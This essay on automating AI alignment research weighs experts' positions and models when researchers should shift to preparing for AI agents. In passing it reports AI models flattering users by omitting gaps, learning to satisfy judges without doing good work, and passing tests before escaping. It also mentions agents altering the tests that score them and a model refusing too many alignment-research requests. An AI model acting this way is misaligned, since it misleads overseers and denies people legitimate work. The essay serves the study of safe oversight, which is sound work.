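A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary science depends on conceptual work more than he allows. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both figures. The commenter thought one group had misunderstood what it was measuring, because the chemicals can clear the gap between cells before the cells reabsorb them.

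Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking that produces it. An experiment could test the explanation once somebody has suggested it. The commenter answered that this works only when the AI points out a problem, because a researcher can usually check a report that a paper is missing something but can't check a report that nothing is missing. The commenter had already seen models flatter people by not mentioning such gaps. This is a serious problem for safety assessments, which depend on claims that nobody has overlooked anything important.

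Carlsmith also takes some comfort in knowing that poor checking slows the automation of other sciences and of capabilities research, because this gives companies commercial reasons to improve checking. Another commenter made the objection, reported earlier, that companies can always measure capabilities by something outside the research, such as revenue, but have no equivalent for alignment. The commenter added that capabilities researchers can recover from a failure and try again. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues on UK AISI's alignment team, makes a related point about tasks that are "unsafe to verify". A capabilities researcher can train a model and see whether it works, but an alignment researcher may have no safe way to observe the outcome that matters.

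Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed, and that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate. He thinks this makes it more important to hold capabilities back, but he doesn't think people should stop trying to automate alignment research. The commenter concluded that the people who worry least about the risk will push ahead fastest, so only laws or strong social norms can slow them down.

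### A method with no second attempt

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* rejects the plan more firmly, on the grounds that companies want to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with methods nobody has tried, and that everyone dies if they fail. The title refers to AI researcher Chris Olah's chart of how hard alignment might be, on which the steam engine represents a fairly easy problem.

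The author argues that even a fairly easy problem could be fatal. Inventors had been building steam pumps for about 70 years when Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Pumps don't need brakes, so he didn't include any, and he is said to have driven into a wall. Somebody could add brakes to his vehicle afterwards. A company that had aligned a human-level system might find that its methods lacked something equally simple only after it had built a superintelligence that passed the tests and escaped. An aligned human-level AI could help with the research, but nobody knows how much it would help, and this becomes harder to judge as people hand over more of the work.

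Others think there will be many attempts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as saying that companies can improve their safeguards gradually with each model. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage, because progress has been smooth and new models need enormous amounts of capital. He therefore thinks people can make mistakes and learn from them. Leike also still favours the smaller goal he proposed in 2022, which is to build an AI about as good as people at alignment research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes him as calling this "much easier".

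Readers of the steam-engine essay objected that the possibility of a new problem at any step doesn't make one likely. One said that most alignment researchers, himself included, consider the plan's risk unacceptably high, which is different from expecting it to fail. The criticism seems fair, since the essay describes ways the plan could fail without showing how probable they are.

Irving gives a reason to think the last step may be different. At DeepMind, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions and avoid racist remarks. When the team trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but would write racist poems. He also points out that a Go program trained only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. An AI more capable than its human judges might similarly learn to satisfy them without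 doing good work.

Irving accepts that models better than Sparrow, which dates from around 2022, may carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably, but he thinks the companies depend on this too much. In both of his examples, people could also see what had gone wrong, because the poems were obviously racist and a stronger Go player was available. In research beyond human ability, mistakes may not be obvious, and there may be no stronger researcher to reveal them.

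Some senior staff at the companies don't claim that gradual improvement will be enough either. Singh reports in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He had earlier been confident that Anthropic could succeed if it only had to train away easily detected bad behaviour. His confidence therefore doesn't extend to the errors Bowkis and colleagues describe.

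### What each position means for funders and researchers

Someone who believes there will be no second attempt should put most of her effort into slowing AI down. A funder could pay for work on treaties and inspections. A researcher at an AI company might move to a government, as Irving recommends, because the companies already have many safety researchers and each extra one adds less. He thinks agreement from fewer than ten people, mainly company chiefs and national leaders, could be enough for a slowdown. Extra time would help even if alignment is solvable. Irving expects that safer training methods may cost more, perhaps two to ten times as much, and no company can easily afford that in a race.

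A funder who finds Bowkis and colleagues persuasive but still expects to need AI labour should pay for checking. In the five-study example, twenty more studies with the same assumption would leave the risk at 2 per cent. If she paid one outside team to test the assumption, and the team had an even chance of noticing if it was false, the risk would fall to 1 per cent. She could also ask for studies that use models from different companies or start from different theories. To reduce how much people have to read, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Researchers would score the result by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from it.

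Carlsmith's position implies going ahead with automated empirical research now and using much of it to improve evaluation. Funding this research could still be useful if the project fails, because it might produce evidence that alignment is too hard, which would support a pause. Garriga-Alonso's position leaves a safety funder much less to do, because if current methods are enough, neither more speculative alignment research nor expensive checking is worth much.

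The remaining option is to favour theory. Gillen, a theorist on Resolution's new team, says most engineers can reason precisely about situations that nobody has seen yet, but AI developers can't. A good theory of how training carries over to new situations would supply what Bowkis and colleagues say is missing, though it may arrive too late.

#### Why Irving is automating research anyway

Irving co-wrote the warning and is also chief scientist of Resolution, which relies on automated research despite its doubts about finishing in time. At its launch, Resolution said that AI able to match people at everything could, by definition, do alignment research. It was more concerned with how much real progress people can get from AI before it becomes misaligned, which requires distinguishing real progress from apparent progress. Resolution considers making this distinction a research problem in its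 own right, and plans to study how automation could fail while trying to make it succeed.

Irving's preference for theory also helps answer this objection. Software can check a formal proof, so agents that work on proofs can learn from a reliable signal instead of a reviewer's approval. Irving also wants AI development to slow down now, so he isn't using automation to argue for continuing at full speed.

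The two roles are consistent, because the paper asks for better ways to supervise automated research, not for people to abandon it. But proofs remove only some of the fuzzy judgements. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether those assumptions describe a real neural network. If many of Resolution's theorems share one unrealistic assumption, they could all mislead in the same way as the five studies.

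Resolution will also have a financial reason to conclude that it is making progress, since its plans to raise more money depend on early success. Its funders would therefore do well to have an outsider judge whether it has succeeded.

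## The costs of moving people before automation arrives

An alignment researcher who drops her project to prepare for AI agents gives up results she could have had within a year. The preparation may be worth much more than those results if useful agents come in time, but otherwise the field loses her work and perhaps also the people she would have trained.

### When moving pays off

Suppose a year of her direct work is worth 1 if usable automation doesn't come in time, but only 0.1 if it does, because agents soon repeat most of it. A year of preparation is worth nothing without automation and 2 with it. If p is the probability that automation comes in time, then on average

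direct work = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9p

preparation = (1 − p) × 0 + p × 2 = 2p

The two are equal when p is 1/2.9, or about 34 per cent. She should move if she thinks automation is more likely than that, and stay otherwise.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Direct work is worth nothing if automation comes | 33% |
| Direct work keeps half its value if automation comes | 40% |
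| She spends half the year retraining | 53% |
| Preparation is worth 0.5 even without automation | 21% |
| She retrains for half the year, and preparation is useful either way | 45% |
| Preparation is worth 20 if automation comes | 5% |

The share of today's work that agents will repeat has little effect on the break-even point, which stays between 33 and 40 per cent. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* expects agents to overtake today's methods quickly, but also suggests that work on those methods can bring unexpected insights into how to evaluate alignment. The break-even point remains in that range whichever consideration matters more. It depends far more on how useful the preparation is. In the earlier example of 500 researchers, a small team's preparation could be worth many times the team's own labour, which is closer to the last row.

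The probability is easy to overestimate because three conditions must all hold. Agents have to become good enough before dangerous systems arrive, she has to get access to them, and people have to be able to tell the agents' good results from their bad ones. If she gives the first condition an 80 per cent chance and each of the others 70 per cent once the earlier ones hold, p is 39 per cent, just enough to justify moving. If the arguments of Bowkis and colleagues persuade her to lower the last figure to 50 per cent, p falls to 28 per cent and she should stay. She can therefore have good reason not to move even if she expects very fast progress in AI.

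### Retraining and unfinished research

Evidence on retraining comes mostly from academia. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who applied for a doctorate in a new discipline were less likely to get in. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to publish exceptional work. People who change discipline may differ from those who don't, so the change may not have caused all of these outcomes. Going from running experiments to designing benchmarks is also a much smaller step than changing discipline. A recommendation from somebody who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, so alignment researchers may find it easier to move with the help of a colleague who already does the new work.

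The damage to the project she leaves depends on who else can continue it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. Only eight of them were at active organisations that specialised in agent foundations, the theory of goals and decision-making. MIRI had accounted for another ten before it turned to policy in 2024. In a line of research this small, one organisation's change of plan can remove half the specialists. Many of these numbers are guesses based on team pages and LinkedIn, and the agent foundations count leaves out people who do such work elsewhere.

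Some work also can't be made up later. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives the example of ageing research, which needs observations of very slow processes. AI could analyse those observations in an afternoon, but it couldn't go back and collect them. An alignment group that records how companies' models change between versions is in a similar position and should be among the last to drop its project.

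### Mentors and junior posts

A senior researcher usually supervises other people. If her supervision lets a junior colleague do one more researcher-year of direct work, moving her loses twice as much direct work and raises the break-even probability from 34 to 53 per cent. The increase would be smaller if she kept supervising after the move.

Supervision is already scarce, and managers told MATS that each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality drops. MATS trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors over four years. At the 21 per cent annual growth reported in the 2025 count, there would be about 730 technical researchers in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish fellowships that year, roughly three for every researcher. One commenter thought the true number of researchers might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than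 the count, but even if it were double, fellows would outnumber the researchers who could train them.

Few of these fellows will find a junior post. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Four (about 6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. Eleven gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four. The sample is small, comes from a single day, and misses jobs that organisations fill without advertising.

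It also doesn't show that automation caused the shortage, since a lack of supervisors would have the same effect. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, suggests that demand for people who run experiments was starting to change by January 2026, partly because coding agents were making the engineering easier. That could help newcomers with good ideas and little programming experience, but only if somebody has time to judge their ideas.

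Resolution admits it may make both problems worse. At its launch it said there were already too few experienced researchers to found new organisations, and that it would try to recruit the same people. It didn't plan to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring, so it might reduce their opportunities. If it recruited all of its target of 40 to 80 staff from the field, it would take between 5 and 11 per cent of those 730 researchers. The real share should be lower, because Resolution will also hire engineers and mathematicians from outside the field.

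Resolution sees this effect as unwelcome because new ideas would become more valuable if automation succeeded, and close contact between generations has produced many new ideas in healthy sciences. It asked for suggestions on how to create posts, similar to postdoctoral positions, for young researchers with their own agendas. It also hoped to share its tools with other organisations and said it might pass on some of its funding. These plans are sensible but vague, and a funder could reasonably ask Resolution to specify a number of junior posts at partner organisations.

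If automation comes within three years, the field can manage without many of the senior researchers whom today's juniors would have become, but it will need them badly if automation takes fifteen. The break-even model leaves out this loss, which strengthens the case against moving people early if automation comes late, when preparation is already worth least.

### Skills that people never learn

People who move to supervising agents may also lose the ability to do the work themselves, and newcomers may never acquire it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several trials with conflicting results. When Shen and Tamkin had software engineers learn a new programming library, those who used AI weren't significantly faster and scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz. But in Contractor and Reyes's trial with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test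 scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI helped people at first but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

The way people used AI may explain the disagreement. In all three cases, people who asked for explanations or hints, or otherwise stayed involved, did better than those who had AI do the task. But people chose how to use it, and weaker learners may have delegated more.

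*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles to try to distinguish between these explanations. Participants solved some puzzles alone, then others with AI available, then more alone. Those who had requested help did worse in the last round. But after the researchers accounted for initial ability and for how hard people had worked on their own, the number of requests no longer predicted how much participants improved. Participants also asked for more help when it was cheaper, which matters for programmes giving fellows larger computing budgets.

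Fellows can still use agents, but a programme could have them diagnose a failed experiment before they ask an agent about it, and sometimes test them without one. These studies were of people learning something new, though, so they provide little evidence about how fast an experienced researcher gets worse at something she has stopped doing.

### A narrower range of ideas

If many people move at once, they may move to the same few topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) summarises a study by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who used AI published more papers, received more citations and led research earlier in their careers, but as a group studied a smaller range of topics. An early version of that study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), describes this as a conflict between what benefits each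 scientist and what benefits science. It also found that subfields with more varied topics had no less impact, so the variety doesn't seem to have been wasteful.

Hao and colleagues studied science in general, but alignment researchers face a similar temptation. A group that wants quick results from agents will choose problems with a clear score, and a funder who pays for such results will encourage that choice. Each decision makes sense by itself, but together they could leave almost nobody working on questions that don't yet have a score, where agents are also least able to replace people.

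*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) takes the opposite view, recommending that the field stop hiring and funding people mainly to run experiments and support those with good research taste instead. Africa expected agents to automate nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, while turning vague concerns into precise questions would become perhaps twice as fast over 18 months. He also thought theory might be automated 6 to 12 months later than experiments, which gives theorists a reason to stay where they are for longer. The recommendation would do the most harm if the 18-month forecast were wrong in either direction, because the field would have funded people for the wrong skill if agents acquired taste early, and would be short of engineers if agents stayed unreliable at experiments.

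### Obsolete tools and restricted models

Coordinal Research's platform gave it a head start, which disappeared when newer models came out. Tools that take little work to build carry less of this risk. *Automating AI safety* lists projects that should take between a week and three months, such as guides to the software that interpretability researchers use. Agents made much larger mistakes with this software than with popular packages. To write a guide, an agent attempts real tasks, notes what went wrong and gives the notes to a fresh agent to test. This takes little human time, so a group loses little if the next model doesn't need the guide.

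The same post describes agents that accidentally changed a test while fixing an error in it, which made some scores meaningless. Its remedy is a prepared workspace where the agent can edit only certain files. A better agent may need fewer instructions, but researchers will still want to stop it from changing the test that scores it.

Groups that rebuild their work around agents, like foundations, may also lose access to the best models. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* thought companies might start selling those models only to large, vetted customers. He suggested that a trusted organisation build a relationship with a leading company early, so it could later give other researchers access. Resolution adds that a company might be willing to share a model but not free to decide alone who gets it.

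Formal access to a model may not be enough either. Africa reports that, in UK AISI's experience, Claude refused too many requests for alignment research. A group can test how much it depends on one company's model by running part of its work on another company's model and on an open model that nobody can withdraw.

### The cost of moving too late

In the break-even example, a researcher who moves when automation doesn't come loses 1. One who stays when it does come gets 0.1 instead of 2, so she loses 1.9. The second loss is almost twice the first, so a researcher should move even if she thinks automation is somewhat less likely than not.

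Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied a similar mistake. They followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, which took off after the neural network AlexNet drew attention in 2012. Researchers who stayed close to their earlier topics published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less citation impact. Those who had been successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly. Most researchers shifted their topics moderately, but impact kept rising for those who moved further from their old work.

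Citations partly reflect fashion, and in 2012 the new methods created work for people, whereas agents may take over the new work too. Deep learning also succeeded, and the study doesn't cover researchers who followed trends that failed. It still suggests that experienced alignment researchers, whose judgement the field most needs, may be slow to notice when they should move. Bao and colleagues also cite evidence that funders adapt to new approaches more slowly than journals and conferences do, so researchers who wait for a grant before preparing may start too late.

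A group that isn't ready to use automation could lose the equivalent of years of work within months. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* estimates that superintelligence will be months or years away once AI makes alignment research more than three times as fast. Suppose agents could make ten researchers ten times as productive, but the group needs six months to organise its data, arrange access and learn to check the results. In those months it does 5 researcher-years of work instead of 50, and the missing 45 would take it four and a half years at its normal pace. Carlsmith warned about this kind of late start, and Hobbhahn hoped to prevent it by having researchers build their pipelines in advance.

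People who stay in direct work can avoid part of this loss by leaving their engineering-heavy projects until last. In an example from *Automating AI safety*, a researcher could spend seven months on a large project. Instead, she does ten small projects in six months, then uses better agents to finish the large one in two more. This order takes one month longer and produces ten more results, but it only works if nobody needs the large project first.

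### Mixed teams, short moves and triggers

Dividing a team between direct work and preparation makes most sense if the first few people to prepare achieve the most. For example, a group of ten might give automation an even chance, with each person's year of direct work worth 0.55 on average. If automation comes, the first three people who prepare contribute 2 each and the rest contribute 1 each. If it doesn't, preparation contributes nothing. On average, the group then produces 5.5 if nobody moves to preparation, 6.5 if everybody does, and 6.85 if three people do.

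Resolution hedges between research ideas with a range of projects, and Coefficient Giving has a separate team for short timelines because it is uncertain when automation will arrive. Africa recommended that his own team concentrate on formulating questions and setting directions while building tools to hand over the engineering.

Reversible moves do less harm if they turn out to be mistakes. A researcher might spend three months preparing one project for agents while still supervising her junior colleagues. Some employers told MATS that they would like four-week trials to assess candidates, and such a trial would also let an experienced researcher test whether she is good at the new work. She should ask what she could go back to, since even a prominent team can disappear, as OpenAI's did after ten months. The student in the earlier example could also reverse her decision, by leaving her doctorate.

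Waiting for better evidence can be worth a lot. Suppose a researcher has two years, is at the break-even point, and will learn after the first year whether automation is coming. Her two years are worth about 1.4 if she commits to either option now, and about 2.0 if she stays for a year and then chooses. Waiting helps only if a single year is still enough time to prepare.

She therefore needs an early trigger. If her projects require agents that can do 80-hour tasks and she needs a year to prepare, she should start when agents' time horizon reaches 10 hours, assuming it doubles every four months. If it doubles every seven months, she can wait until it reaches about 24 hours.

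Africa put the best horizon at about 14.5 hours in March 2026, though he cited a colleague who thought this too high. The first trigger would therefore already have been met, and METR cannot reliably measure a horizon as long as the second requires. Even a reliable figure might be a poor guide to her own research if that research is less clear-cut than METR's tasks.

A group could base a better trigger for moving people on its own work. It might set aside five finished but unpublished projects, give their research questions to each new generation of agents, and have outsiders grade the results without knowing who produced them. It could move two people when agents do acceptable work on two of the five projects, and three more when agents do acceptable work on four. Africa similarly recommended testing new models on theory, risk modelling, and proposing and rating research directions. He would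 also watch for new ways to check claims about alignment, which could make work that now needs human judgement much easier to automate.

ARIA came closest to using such a trigger when it cancelled its competition for a specialised AI team, and Resolution has tied its later fundraising to early success. Neither has published a threshold for moving staff, and no other group in the field appears to have. A threshold for moving people back would be just as useful. For instance, if agents still fail four of the five projects after 18 months, the group could return most of its preparers to direct work and keep one person to test the next model.
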